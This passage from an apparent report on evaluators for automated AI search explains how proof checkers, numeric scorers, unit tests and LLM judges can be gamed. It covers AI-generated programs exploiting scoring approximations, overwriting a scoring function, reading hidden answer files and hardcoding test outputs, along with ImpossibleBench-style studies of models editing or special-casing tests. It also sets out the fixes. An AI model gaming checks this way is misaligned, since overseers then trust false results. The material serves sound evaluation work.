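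The release notes in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describe three later bugs, each of which made it possible to prove a contradiction. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who used the company's internal models, reported all three. Nanoda rejected the exploits of one bug but accepted the bogus proof from another. The third was a memory fault in the software that runs Lean's official kernel, which nanoda does not use. Another checker, lean4lean, is less independent because its author adapted it from the official kernel, and it shared the Collatz bug.

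All three of Selsam's reports needed deliberately constructed input, so they give little reason to doubt ordinary mathematics in Lean. There is also no documented case of an agent search finding a kernel bug by itself. If one did, a candidate that used the bug to prove a contradiction could prove every theorem in the search split and would outscore any candidate that didn't exploit it. Designers can easily check for this by including a few statements they know to be false, since an accepted proof of any of them would show that something is wrong with the evaluator.

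### Checking a constructed object

For some mathematical results, the search doesn't have to produce a formal proof, only an object that a program can check directly. *AI as a research partner* (Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan, 2025) describes one such case, involving MAX-4-CUT, the problem of dividing the nodes of a network into four groups so that as many connections as possible run between different groups. Researchers knew that approximating the best answer to within a factor of 0.9883 is intractable in general. To lower that figure, they needed a better "gadget", a small network that translates pieces of a known hard problem into pieces of this one.

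AlphaEvolve found a gadget with 19 nodes that lowers the figure to 0.987. It also sped up the program that checks gadgets by a factor of 10,000, which made the search feasible. The researchers then checked the final gadgets with the original, slow program, so an error in the fast checker could have misdirected the search but could not have produced a false theorem.

Here too, the check covers only part of the claim. A person has to show that a valid gadget implies the theorem, and the checking program is ordinary code that doesn't rely on a kernel. Epoch AI, a research organisation that builds mathematics benchmarks, reports that such checkers accept wrong answers and reject right ones. It now requires Lean proofs for a set of open problems, partly for this reason and partly because most open problems need a general proof rather than an object. Checks that use rounded decimals have further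 problems, which are discussed with numeric scores.

Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, used AlphaEvolve for a different purpose. The search evolved programs that were supposed to construct objects for many different inputs, such as rebuilding a graph from fragments of it. A graph's vertices carry arbitrary labels, and a program may do well only because it suits the labels in the test set. Bérczi therefore applied S random relabellings σ<sub>1</sub>, …, σ<sub>S</sub> to an input x and gave the program p its worst result:

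$$\text{score}(p, x) = \min_{1 \le t \le S} s(p, \sigma_t x)$$

This stops a program from gaining from a lucky labelling, but the program can still overfit in other ways because the underlying graphs are still a fixed list. A check can establish that one constructed object is valid, but no finite number of checks can establish that a program will work on every graph.

### From proved theorems to good agents

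The same holds for agents that prove theorems. Suppose a search scores each candidate on 100 correctly formalised theorems, using a checker that never errs. Every verdict is exact, but the average is still only an estimate of how many other theorems the agent could prove. Checking each proof does not change this, because the proofs are about mathematics, whereas the Gödel machine required proofs about the agent itself.

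In an extreme case, a candidate's agent harness contains a file with proofs of the 100 theorems, and the agent looks up the right one. It scores 100% but may fail on a new theorem. Unlike a memorised test output, a stored proof is a real solution, so the checker's verdicts are all correct and the problem is overfitting. *Formal Conjectures* addresses a milder form of this risk. Its frozen set of 100 solved statements includes some whose proofs are already in the public repository, and a model may recall them even if the evaluators hide them during the test. A newer set leaves such statements out.

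Exact proof checking also doesn't remove selection luck. Claude Opus 5 proved an average of 38.6% of the frozen set in a single attempt without tools, with a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points over ten runs. If a search compared 50 candidates that all had this same true average, with independent and roughly normal variation between runs, the top score would be about 43%.

The choice of theorems adds more uncertainty. If the 100 statements were a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error of a 38.6% score would be about 4.9 points, more than twice the spread between runs. Even a perfect score would leave some doubt, because an agent that can prove only 97% of the theorems in a pool will prove all of a random 100 about one time in twenty. That calculation assumes that the search never used those 100 theorems. If it did, a perfect score doesn't limit how often the agent might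 fail on other theorems.

A prover can perform much worse on new problems than on known ones, even when the new ones are easy. *RePro* (2026) tested DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on rewritten benchmark problems and found that it performed worse than its reported scores suggested. One task was to show that (x + 5)(x − 4) − x(x − 1) equals 2x − 20, which takes a few lines of school algebra. The prover used a general-purpose arithmetic tactic that could not finish the proof, although Lean has a tactic made for such identities. Lean correctly rejected the attempt. But even if Lean had correctly accepted every proof on the original benchmark, those results would not have predicted this failure.

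## Numeric scores: what the formula leaves out

A proof checker can only accept or reject, but for many problems a program can compute how good an answer is, such as how tightly a set of shapes is packed or how many microseconds a piece of code takes. An outer loop can use such scores often because they take little compute. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems, usually by having it write programs that search for a good object. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and its score is that of the best object it finds. One compute-intensive call to a language model can therefore result in millions of objects being scored.

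A numeric score can also show progress before the search reaches its goal. One of the problems is whether seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius can all touch one another. A count of touching cylinders stays the same as two of them move closer, until they meet. Georgiev and colleagues instead scored how far each pair was from touching, and the search became faster and more successful.

Code that scores a fixed object gives the same result every time, so an object can't be selected because of a lucky score. A program may find a good packing by chance, but the packing is still good. This is an advantage over scoring an agent, whose next run may go differently.

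According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of the problems, matched it on 36, and fell short on the rest. But Georgiev and colleagues also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the scoring code. Most of these flaws were reasonable approximations of quantities that a computer could not easily calculate exactly.

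### Approximations that favour the candidate

The first problem the team tried was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. Mathematicians had already proved that the best possible value lies between 0.37 and 0.411. Calculating the overlap requires integration, which a computer usually approximates from the function's values at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that got an impossibly high score by exploiting the approximation.

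Georgiev and colleagues would allow only bounded step functions with fixed-width steps if they tried the problem again. The integral of a step function is a finite sum, so the evaluator can calculate it exactly. They had used this restriction on related problems and improved the known bounds.

In another case, AlphaEvolve exploited a geometric flaw in its evaluator. The task was to find the smallest possible share of triangles in a network for any given share of connections, and to trace this minimum with 100 points, each representing a possible network. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, where smaller was better. But parts of the true curve bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below the curve, where no network exists. AlphaEvolve spaced its points to cut off as much of the bulge as it could, and its area came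 out smaller than the proven minimum. Georgiev and colleagues had told it only to find 100 lists of numbers, not what problem it was solving.

They fixed this by using what they knew about the curve. As the share of connections ρ rises, the minimum share of triangles T(ρ) never falls, and it never rises more than three times as fast as ρ. A point (ρ<sub>i</sub>, t<sub>i</sub>) from a real network therefore limits the curve on both sides:

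$$T(\rho) \le t_i \;\text{ for } \rho \le \rho_i, \qquad T(\rho) \le t_i + 3(\rho - \rho_i) \;\text{ for } \rho > \rho_i$$

The new score was the area under all of these limits. It can't be smaller than the true area, however the candidate spaces its points. The evaluator still approximates the area, but any error now makes the candidate's score worse.

Georgiev and colleagues noticed the flaw because they knew the right answer. On an open problem, they might have mistaken a record score for a discovery. It therefore makes sense to test an evaluator on a solved problem first, and to treat any score beyond a proven limit as a sign of a bug.

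Conditions that must hold everywhere cause similar trouble. Suppose a function f must never be negative, and the evaluator checks it at points a distance h apart. A function can pass and still dip below zero between two points. A finer grid makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. If f can't change faster than L per unit, however, every x lies within h/2 of a checked point, so

$$f(x) \ge \min_k f(x_k) - \frac{Lh}{2}$$

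With L = 10 and h = 0.001, the evaluator can guarantee the condition by requiring a value of at least 0.005 at every checked point. This rejects some valid functions that come close to zero, but the guarantee is usually worth that loss.

### Tolerances and degenerate shapes

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so an evaluator often has to accept two quantities as equal when they differ very slightly. A search can exploit this tolerance. Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. To find a counterexample, AlphaEvolve needed a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others equally far away. Crowding vertices together can produce a false one. If four consecutive vertices are spaced δ apart, their distances to any other vertex differ by at most 3δ, which any fixed tolerance will accept once δ is small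 enough.

A search can shrink the error in a polygon's distances by moving vertices closer together. Georgiev and colleagues guarded against this by fixing the polygon's overall size and dividing the error by the square of the shortest side. If that side has length δ, an error of about δ counts as about 1/δ, which grows as the vertices move together. With this score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at the same distance from it, which mathematicians already knew to exist, but it found none with four.

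The cylinder problem also needed a safeguard, because the usual formula for the distance between two lines divides by a number that approaches zero as the lines become parallel, and this magnifies rounding errors. The researchers required the cylinders to meet inside a cube with sides of length 100, which rules out nearly parallel cylinders that meet only very far away.

More exact arithmetic also helps, but it is slower. For a problem about where a function last changes sign, the team compared a fast verifier that used rounded decimals, which they call "leaky", with a slower one that used exact fractions. As with the MAX-4-CUT gadgets, an exact check at the end rejects false results but doesn't prevent the search from wasting time on them, so it helps to run the slow verifier on every candidate the search might keep.

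A tolerance is harmless if a theorem guarantees an exact solution near the approximate one. The kissing problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve raised the best known number in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. Its arrangement had numerical errors small enough for a mathematical argument to turn it into an exact one. For another problem, about distributing points evenly on a sphere, the evaluator accepted any error below 10<sup>−8</sup>. AlphaEvolve found several arrangements that would beat the published records, but Georgiev and colleagues call them only high-precision candidates and leave it to future work to certify that exact solutions lie nearby.

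### Penalties and outright rejection

Many problems combine a quantity to maximise with rules that a solution must obey. One common approach is to let candidates break the rules but subtract a penalty:

$$\text{objective} = \text{score} - w \times \text{violation}$$

Suppose the best valid candidate scores 100, and an invalid one scores 130 with a violation of 2. The invalid candidate's objective is 130 − 2w, so it loses only if w is above 15. A designer might choose 20 to be safe. The invalid candidate then gets 90, but another invalid candidate with the same violation and a score of 150 gets 110 and wins.

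In general, an invalid candidate with score s and violation v loses to a valid one with score s* only if

$$w > \frac{s - s^*}{v}$$

If the score s has no upper limit, a search may find one high enough to outweigh the penalty for a violation, however large the fixed penalty weight w is. Even a limited score can cause problems if violations can be very small. A candidate that scores 101 with a violation of 0.001 beats one that scores 100 with no violation unless w is at least 1000. A fixed weight is safe only when the score gained per unit of violation has an upper limit that the designer knows.

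Georgiev and colleagues used a score with such a ceiling for another Erdős problem, which asks for the largest set of whole numbers up to N in which every pair satisfies a certain rule. They divided the set's size by N, then subtracted the number of pairs that broke the rule. The first term can't exceed 1 and each bad pair subtracts 1, so any set with a positive score must be valid.

How a designer measures a violation also matters. In packing problems, Georgiev and colleagues penalised the area of overlap between shapes, and they report choosing the penalty so that no locally best arrangement would contain an overlap. Penalising area doesn't guarantee this by itself. Suppose the corner of one square pokes straight into the flat side of another to a depth d, and this lets the container shrink by d. The overlap is a triangle of area d². If the penalty is w times the area, the overlap improves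 the score whenever wd² is less than d, which is true for every d below 1/w. A larger w makes the best overlap smaller but never removes it. A penalty of w times the depth would remove it as soon as w exceeded 1.

Outright rejection avoids these calculations. For a problem about fitting squares into a larger square, Georgiev and colleagues gave any arrangement with overlapping or protruding squares a score of minus infinity, so no invalid arrangement could win. But an arrangement with one tiny overlap then gets the same score as one that is far from valid, so the score doesn't show which is closer to working. Designers can use a penalty to guide the search and still reject any result that fails a strict check. Either way, they have to write a check that covers all the rules.

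### The evaluators that AgentDiscover's developers corrected

Published evaluators sometimes lack such a check. In *AgentDiscover*, Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a coding agent plans the search and writes the candidate programs. While adapting evaluators from earlier work, they found several that gave high scores to programs that had not done the task.

In one task, a program has to recover a clean signal from a noisy one. The evaluator rewarded smoothness and correlation with the clean signal, but didn't check that the output had the right length. One candidate returned only two samples and scored 0.9259. Two points always lie on a straight line, so the output had no changes of direction and an almost perfect correlation.

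In another task, LLM-SQL, the goal is to reorder a table's rows so that a language model can reuse as much earlier computation as possible. The evaluator never checked that the result contained the original rows. A candidate that repeated one long row scored 0.994, while the best valid reordering scored 0.737. The fix for both tasks was to check the output's size and contents against the original data before scoring it.

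The developers compared AgentDiscover with four other search systems on the signal task, first using the original evaluator and then a corrected one.

| System | Original evaluator | Corrected evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 0.6420 | 0.7286 |
| EvoX | 0.7306 | 0.7288 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.8171 | 0.7635 |
| CORAL | 0.8229 | 0.7790 |
| AgentDiscover | 0.9259 | 0.7948 |

The ranking doesn't change after the correction, but AgentDiscover's lead over CORAL shrinks from 0.103 to 0.016. That lead is weak evidence that AgentDiscover is better, because Farahbakhsh and colleagues took the other systems' original scores from earlier work and reran those systems with only one run for each entry. OpenEvolve's score rose by 0.087, although the correction only rejects bad outputs and can't raise the score of any given program. The rise must come from differences between the runs or their settings,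 and it is more than five times AgentDiscover's remaining lead. Such differences could also explain the drop in CORAL's score, so the drop doesn't show that CORAL's earlier program exploited the flaw.

The corrected scores have a further problem. The formula penalises the clean signal's natural oscillations, so the clean signal itself scores only 0.727. All five systems score higher, although no output can be closer to the clean signal than the signal itself. Above 0.727, a higher score may simply reflect more smoothing. Farahbakhsh and colleagues point out the flaw but kept the formula so that their scores would be comparable with earlier ones. This is understandable for a published comparison, but a search for a useful filter should use a different formula.

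Some evaluators also allowed tampering because they ran the candidate's code in the same process that calculated the score. One candidate replaced the function that measured correlation and scored 200 million on the signal task. In an average over 200 tasks, that result would add a million points, whereas a false pass on a pass-or-fail benchmark of the same size would add only half a percentage point. The developers now run candidates separately and send only their proposed solutions to the scoring process. A limit on possible scores would also have caught this result, but not a forged score below the limit.

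The last group of defects exposed data that candidates were supposed to predict. In a load-balancing task, programs that read the hidden file of future workloads raised their balance score from 0.25 to 0.44. The agent also learned the workloads from what its programs printed, since every evaluation replayed the same workloads in the same order. Later programs contained the answers, which raised the best score to 0.201, from 0.153 without the leaked data. The developers removed the hidden file from the candidates' environment and stopped returning printed output to the agent.

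### Timing GPU kernels

A GPU kernel is a small program that performs an operation, such as multiplying matrices, on a graphics processor. Kernels are an attractive target for automated search because faster ones save money and a clock can measure the improvement. But the evaluator also has to establish that the kernel's answer is right.

The best-known failure is Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer. In February 2025, the company announced that the system had produced kernels 10 to 100 times faster than common implementations. Outside programmers soon found that some of the claimed speedups were false. Sakana AI acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

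In one flaw of this type, the evaluator computes the reference answer first and then gives the candidate memory that still contains it. A kernel that does nothing can then appear to have produced the right output. The evaluator can prevent this by running the candidate first, in memory filled with meaningless values.

Rounding makes correctness harder to judge. A faster kernel often adds numbers in a different order, which slightly changes the result, so the evaluator has to allow some error. If it allows errors of 0.01 and the right answers are all around 0.001, a kernel that returns only zeros will pass. Measuring the error relative to the correct answer fixes this case. A kernel may also work only for the input sizes and values in the test, so the evaluator should vary both.

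A GPU usually works in the background while the main program continues, so an evaluator timing a kernel has to wait for the GPU to finish before stopping the clock. Otherwise, it may measure only how long it took to start the job. If it repeats the measurement on the same input, it may also reward a kernel that stores its first answer and returns it again. Using a new input for each measurement would prevent this.

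Even with a correct clock, the same kernel's measured time varies slightly between runs. If 50 kernels are equally fast and each measurement has a standard deviation of 2%, the fastest measurement will on average be about 4.5% below the true time. On one GPU task, AgentDiscover's kernel took 2,080 microseconds, about 5% less than the 2,198 reported for an earlier system. Farahbakhsh and colleagues give no estimate of the timing error and advise caution about small margins. Retiming the winner many times would remove most of the effect of luck on its score.

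One of their other tasks avoids the noise by using a simulated processor, which counts the steps, or cycles, a program takes. AgentDiscover's program took 960 cycles, which is 153.9 times faster than the simple starting program but only 12.6% below the best competing system's 1,098. The first comparison mostly reflects how slow the starting program was. The count also applies only to the simulated processor, so a search for faster code on real hardware still has to time the code there.

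## Unit tests: a sample of the required behaviour

For most software, nobody has a formula for how good a program is. Programmers rely on unit tests instead. A program f passes a suite of n tests, with inputs x<sub>i</sub> and expected outputs y<sub>i</sub>, if

$$f(x_i) = y_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n$$

Unit tests check a program's behaviour only on the inputs they include. Passing them is therefore evidence that the program is correct, but not proof, and the strength of that evidence depends on which incorrect programs would also have passed. *SWE-ABS* (2026), which describes a method for strengthening the tests in SWE-bench, says that passing developers' tests is necessary but not sufficient for a patch (a code change) to be correct.

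### Three tests for leap years

Suppose the task is to write a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. The rule is that years divisible by 4 are leap years, except for century years that are not divisible by 400. The suite has three tests: 2023 is not a leap year, while 2024 and 2000 are. At least three programs pass:

- a correct program that applies the whole rule
- a shortcut that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4
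- a lookup table that answers yes for 2000 and 2024 and no for every other year

Of the 800 years from 1601 to 2400, the table gets 192 wrong and the shortcut gets six wrong (1700, 1800, 1900, 2100, 2200 and 2300). Both get the same test results as the correct program.

A randomised test picks years at random and compares the function's answers with those of a trusted calendar program. This usually catches a function that is often wrong, but it can easily miss rare errors. A function that is wrong on a share p of the inputs passes n independent draws with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. With 20 draws, the table passes 0.4% of the time and the shortcut passes 86% of the time. Reducing the shortcut's chance of passing to 5% takes about 400 draws.

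They also require a source of right answers, and if a trusted program already exists, there is usually little need to search for another. Property-based tests avoid this need by checking a rule that must hold for every input, such as that any eight consecutive years include a leap year. The table breaks this rule for 98% of starting years, so one random draw will almost certainly expose it, but the shortcut never breaks it. A better rule is that any 400 consecutive years contain exactly 97 leap years. Both programs fail this test on the first draw, with the shortcut counting 100.

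In an outer loop, the random inputs also have to change. If the evaluation harness reuses the same years and reports the failures, a lookup table can grow until it covers them all. But drawing different inputs for each candidate makes some suites easier than others, so luck has more influence on which candidate is selected. Designers can limit both problems by drawing new inputs for each cycle and giving the same ones to every candidate compared in that cycle.

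An agent search scores the agent that writes the function. If agents can see the tests, one that tends to write lookup tables can score as well as one that works out the rule. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls code specialised to the visible tests "visible-test overfitting". Under the definitions used here, the leap-year table is gaming, because it passes the tests without implementing the rule.

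### GenProg and the patches that deleted features

GenProg, the repair system that "fixed" a sorting program by returning an empty list, was an early large-scale trial of unit tests as a fitness function. It changes a faulty program at random and scores each version by the number of tests it passes. Its developers reported that it repaired 55 of 105 defects in real software. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) reran the published patches and examined those that actually passed the tests.

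| | Patches | Defects covered |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as repairs | 414 | 55 |
| Right output on every test input | 110 | 18 |
| Correct | 5 | 2 |

The 304 patches that failed the rerun originally passed because the testing code was faulty. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, whatever image it produced. This let through 137 bad patches. The other 167 were for the programming language PHP. The test script was written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a crash could count as a pass. Such a pass is tampering under the earlier definitions, even though the changes were random.

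Of the 110 patches that gave the right outputs, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. Typically, only one test exercised the faulty feature, so removing the feature was enough to pass. Some of the bugs were safety checks that rejected valid input. GenProg removed the checks, which in one case reopened a known security hole in libtiff. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a repair system that can only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 defects and correct patches for three, more than GenProg in both cases.

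Stronger tests eventually stopped GenProg from producing incorrect patches, but did not help it find correct ones. Qi and colleagues corrected the testing code, added tests that exposed each bad patch, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. One likely reason is that GenProg's possible edits included few correct repairs. The score also gave the search little guidance, because most defects had only one failing test, so the unrepaired program was already one point short of a perfect score.

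Language models' patches are much better than random changes, but the tests used to check them have similar gaps. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that patches can pass all of the developers' tests and still be wrong. Of the patches judged certainly incorrect, 36.4% were wrong because they made an extra, faulty change to the program's behaviour.

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, examines whether maintainers, the people responsible for a project's code, would accept AI-written pull requests (PRs, or proposed code changes). Four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 of them, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests,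 even after adjusting for inconsistency in their decisions. Maintainers sometimes turn down working code, for instance when it is hard to maintain, so this figure is not an error rate. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would have.

### SpecBench: features that work only separately

The gap between passing tests and working properly can be much larger when an agent has to build a whole program. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, set 30 such tasks, from a data-format parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which exercises one feature. The researchers then run held-out tests that combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test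 may do both in one query. A reference program passes both suites, so the tasks are possible. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

$$\Delta = s_{visible} - s_{held\text{-}out}$$

Each coding agent worked inside an outer search that chose which version of the program to develop further. The search was over programs, with the agent held fixed, but its choices depended on test scores just as an agent search's do. One of the search methods was AIDE, which Zhao and colleagues' own company, Weco AI, developed. On the task of building a C compiler, a single AIDE run produced these two versions:

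| Version | Visible tests | Held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler, 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% |
| Lookup table, 2,900 lines | 97% | 0% |

OpenAI's Codex agent had built the table by recording the correct outputs for the visible test programs. AIDE's search, working as designed, selected this useless table over the real compiler because the table scored higher.

Such blatant shortcuts were rare. More often, the agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed all of its visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap between the two pass rates as evidence of gaming, but tests that combine features are also harder to pass. If every feature independently works 95% of the time, a program written without gaming passes 95% of the single-feature tests but only 77% of tests that combine five features. The gap is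 therefore a poor guide to how the agent behaved, but a better one to how far the visible score overstates the program's quality, which is what matters when a search relies on that score.

Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests, but their held-out results varied widely. The gap between the two scores was larger for larger programs. Its 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the reference program's size, though the fit is loose (R² = 0.21). More capable models had smaller gaps. The search method had no consistent effect. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, had a gap of 43 to 48 points under all three methods.

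More searching didn't close the gap either, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. The group had seen something similar in an earlier study, where agents optimised the speed of GPU kernels in isolation and the researchers then measured their speed in a full training workload. The difference between the two success rates rose from 26.4 percentage points after ten steps to 57.8 after a hundred.

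Showing the agent some combined tests cut the gap on the SQL database task from 35 points to 9, but it widened the gap on the C compiler by 25 points and made little difference on several other tasks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that richer tests help when an agent can do the work but has had no signal to do it.

Even a large suite can miss an entire type of behaviour. Under human supervision, Claude Opus 4.6 used a standard suite of over 900 test programs to write a 186,000-line C compiler, which passes all of them. On SpecBench, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all of the difference came from invalid programs that it compiled instead of reporting an error. The standard suite checks only valid programs, so adding more tests of the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

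### ImpossibleBench: tests that no correct program can pass

SpecBench's gap includes both ordinary bugs and shortcuts. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, separated the two by making the tests contradict the task. They altered 349 tasks from SWE-bench and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming problems. In one version of each task, they changed a single expected output. In another, they kept the original test and added a copy that expects a different output for the same input. They told agents to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any flawed test, so any agent that passed had broken its instructions.

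GPT-5, released by OpenAI in 2025, passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected test output had been changed and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench tasks with one changed output, it passed only 2.9%. Models sometimes edited the tests, and sometimes wrote code that recognised a test and treated it as a special case. None of these tasks could be passed honestly, so the rates don't show how often agents take shortcuts on ordinary tasks.

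The agent harness strongly affects these rates, which is the most relevant result for an agent search. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate was 92% under loosely worded instructions and 1% under the strictest. The wording made no statistically significant difference to scores on the original tasks. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, giving GPT-5 a way to stop and ask for human help cut its rate from 54% to 9%, though this had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Allowing several submissions raised the average pass rate across models from 80% to 83% on the original SWE-bench tasks and from 33% to 38% on the contradictory ones.

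An outer loop that rewrites prompts and control code can change all of these settings. If 5% of the search split has visible tests that contradict the description, and GPT-5 behaves as it did on LiveCodeBench, replacing the strict instructions with the loose ones would raise the score by 0.05 × (92 − 1), or about 4.6 points. There would be no measurable loss on the other tasks, so the search would probably keep that edit.

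Hiding the tests removes most of this incentive. When Zhong and colleagues hid them, the pass rate on impossible tasks fell to nearly zero, but scores on the original tasks fell too. Making the tests read-only preserved legitimate performance and stopped models from editing the tests, but models could still write code that special-cased them. Hidden tests also have to be inaccessible to the model. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that cheating is pervasive among frontier coding models, including searching the file system for answers left there.

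Newer models still take these shortcuts, at very different rates. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) tested three Anthropic models on the LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 (2.8%), and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120 (1.7%). All of the passes used a special case, and none were on tasks with contradictory tests, so Sonnet's rate on the tasks with one changed output was 43%. Ghosh allowed three submissions where Zhong and colleagues allowed ten, and the setups differed in other ways, so comparing this rate with GPT-5's 2.9% would be unwise.

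*Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of an Anthropic system card, gives results for a different set of impossible coding problems. Claude Mythos Preview took shortcuts on 37.5% of them, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged shortcuts. The older Opus 4.6 did so on 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively. Training seems to have reduced the behaviour in some models, but designers can't assume that a newer or stronger model will be free of it.

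### Tests that reject correct programs

Correct patches often fail developers' tests, so passing those tests is not a necessary condition for correctness. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the 138.

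In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the task description left out. One patch originally fixed three issues, and its tests covered all three, but the task described only one. A further 5.1% had other problems.

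OpenAI audited problems that a model had struggled with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are flawed, even though human reviewers had already screened them. The Darwin Gödel Machine's coding scores come from this benchmark.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while experienced engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Some of the broken tasks reject correct work, but others have tests too weak to catch incomplete fixes. Weak tests were the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agents and researcher, and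 in 9.4% according to the engineers.

By then, the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, solving only the sound tasks would give a score of at most 70%, so the best models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests could explain much of this. A model can also pass an overly strict test by knowing or guessing what the test's author chose. In the earlier audit, GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the Django project, required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes.

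A test that some candidates can pass by guessing does more damage than one that rejects every candidate, which only wastes a task, as an unprovable theorem does. In a hypothetical set of tasks, for example, 30% might have tests that accept a correct fix only if it also matches an unstated choice by the test's author.

| | Correct fixes | Unstated choices matched | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 10% | 43.8% |
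| Agent B | 55% | 50% | 46.8% |

Agent A's score is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 60% × 0.1, and Agent B's is calculated the same way. The search ranks B higher, although A fixes more bugs. An edit that turned A into B might add an instruction to recall the names used in later versions of the project, or to fix nearby problems that the issue doesn't mention. Recalling later names is of no use on a private codebase that the model has never seen, and users may well not want the extra fixes. A proposer that can read the hidden tests of failed tasks, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's could, is well placed to find such edits.

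Adding tests alone doesn't solve this, because each new test might also reject a correct program. If each of 50 tests independently has a 1% chance of doing so, the suite will reject about 40% of correct programs. *SWE-ABS* tries to reduce both errors by generating plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then adding tests that reject those patches without depending on details specific to the original fix.

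Before a search, designers can also run the test suite on several correct solutions by different programmers and several programs they know to be wrong. If a correct solution fails, that suggests a test is too strict, and if a wrong program passes, that suggests a test is missing. SWE-bench supplies only one reference solution for each task, and the tests usually come from the same pull request. The reference could therefore pass even if a test rejects every other correct solution.

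## LLM judges: graders whose errors can be learned

Essays, research papers and open-ended plans have no single right answer to test against, so a search over agents that produce them usually relies on an LLM judge.

A judge's opinion can become a score in several ways. With a rubric, the judge marks the output on a list of criteria, and a program averages the marks. In a pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two outputs, and a candidate's score is the share of comparisons it wins. A panel combines several judges by averaging their scores, taking a majority vote or requiring all of them to approve.

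### Averaging removes noise and keeps bias

A judge may give the same essay 72 points on one run and 68 on the next. Its score S consists of the essay's quality Q, a systematic bias B and a random error ε:

$$S = Q + B + \varepsilon$$

If the random errors are independent with standard deviation σ, averaging m gradings reduces their standard deviation to σ/√m. B stays the same however large m is.

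Suppose two candidates both write essays worth 70 points. One of them writes at greater length, and the judge gives long essays 5 points too many. With a random error of 10 points per essay, the long-winded candidate gets the higher average this often:

| Essays graded per candidate | Long-winded candidate wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64% |
| 25 | 96% |
| 100 | over 99.9% |

An unbiased judge would pick each of two equally good candidates half the time. Grading more essays reduces random error but not this judge's bias toward length, so the long-winded candidate wins more often. Over 100 essays, it would beat a concise candidate 92% of the time even if the concise candidate's essays were really 3 points better.

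A search also has many candidates to choose from. If five of 50 equally good candidates write long essays, and the judge grades 25 essays from each, one of those five will win about 96% of the time. Its descendants then inherit the habit of writing long essays. This is gaming, so neither a rerun nor new essay topics would expose it.

A judge's bias does not change the ranking if it affects all candidates equally, but extreme leniency can still do harm by pushing all the scores towards the top. In *UXBench* (2026), a benchmark of user experience with AI assistants, judges based on Google's Gemini models rated almost every model's outputs "Good", often more than 90% of the time, which made it hard to tell the models apart.

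### What current judges favour

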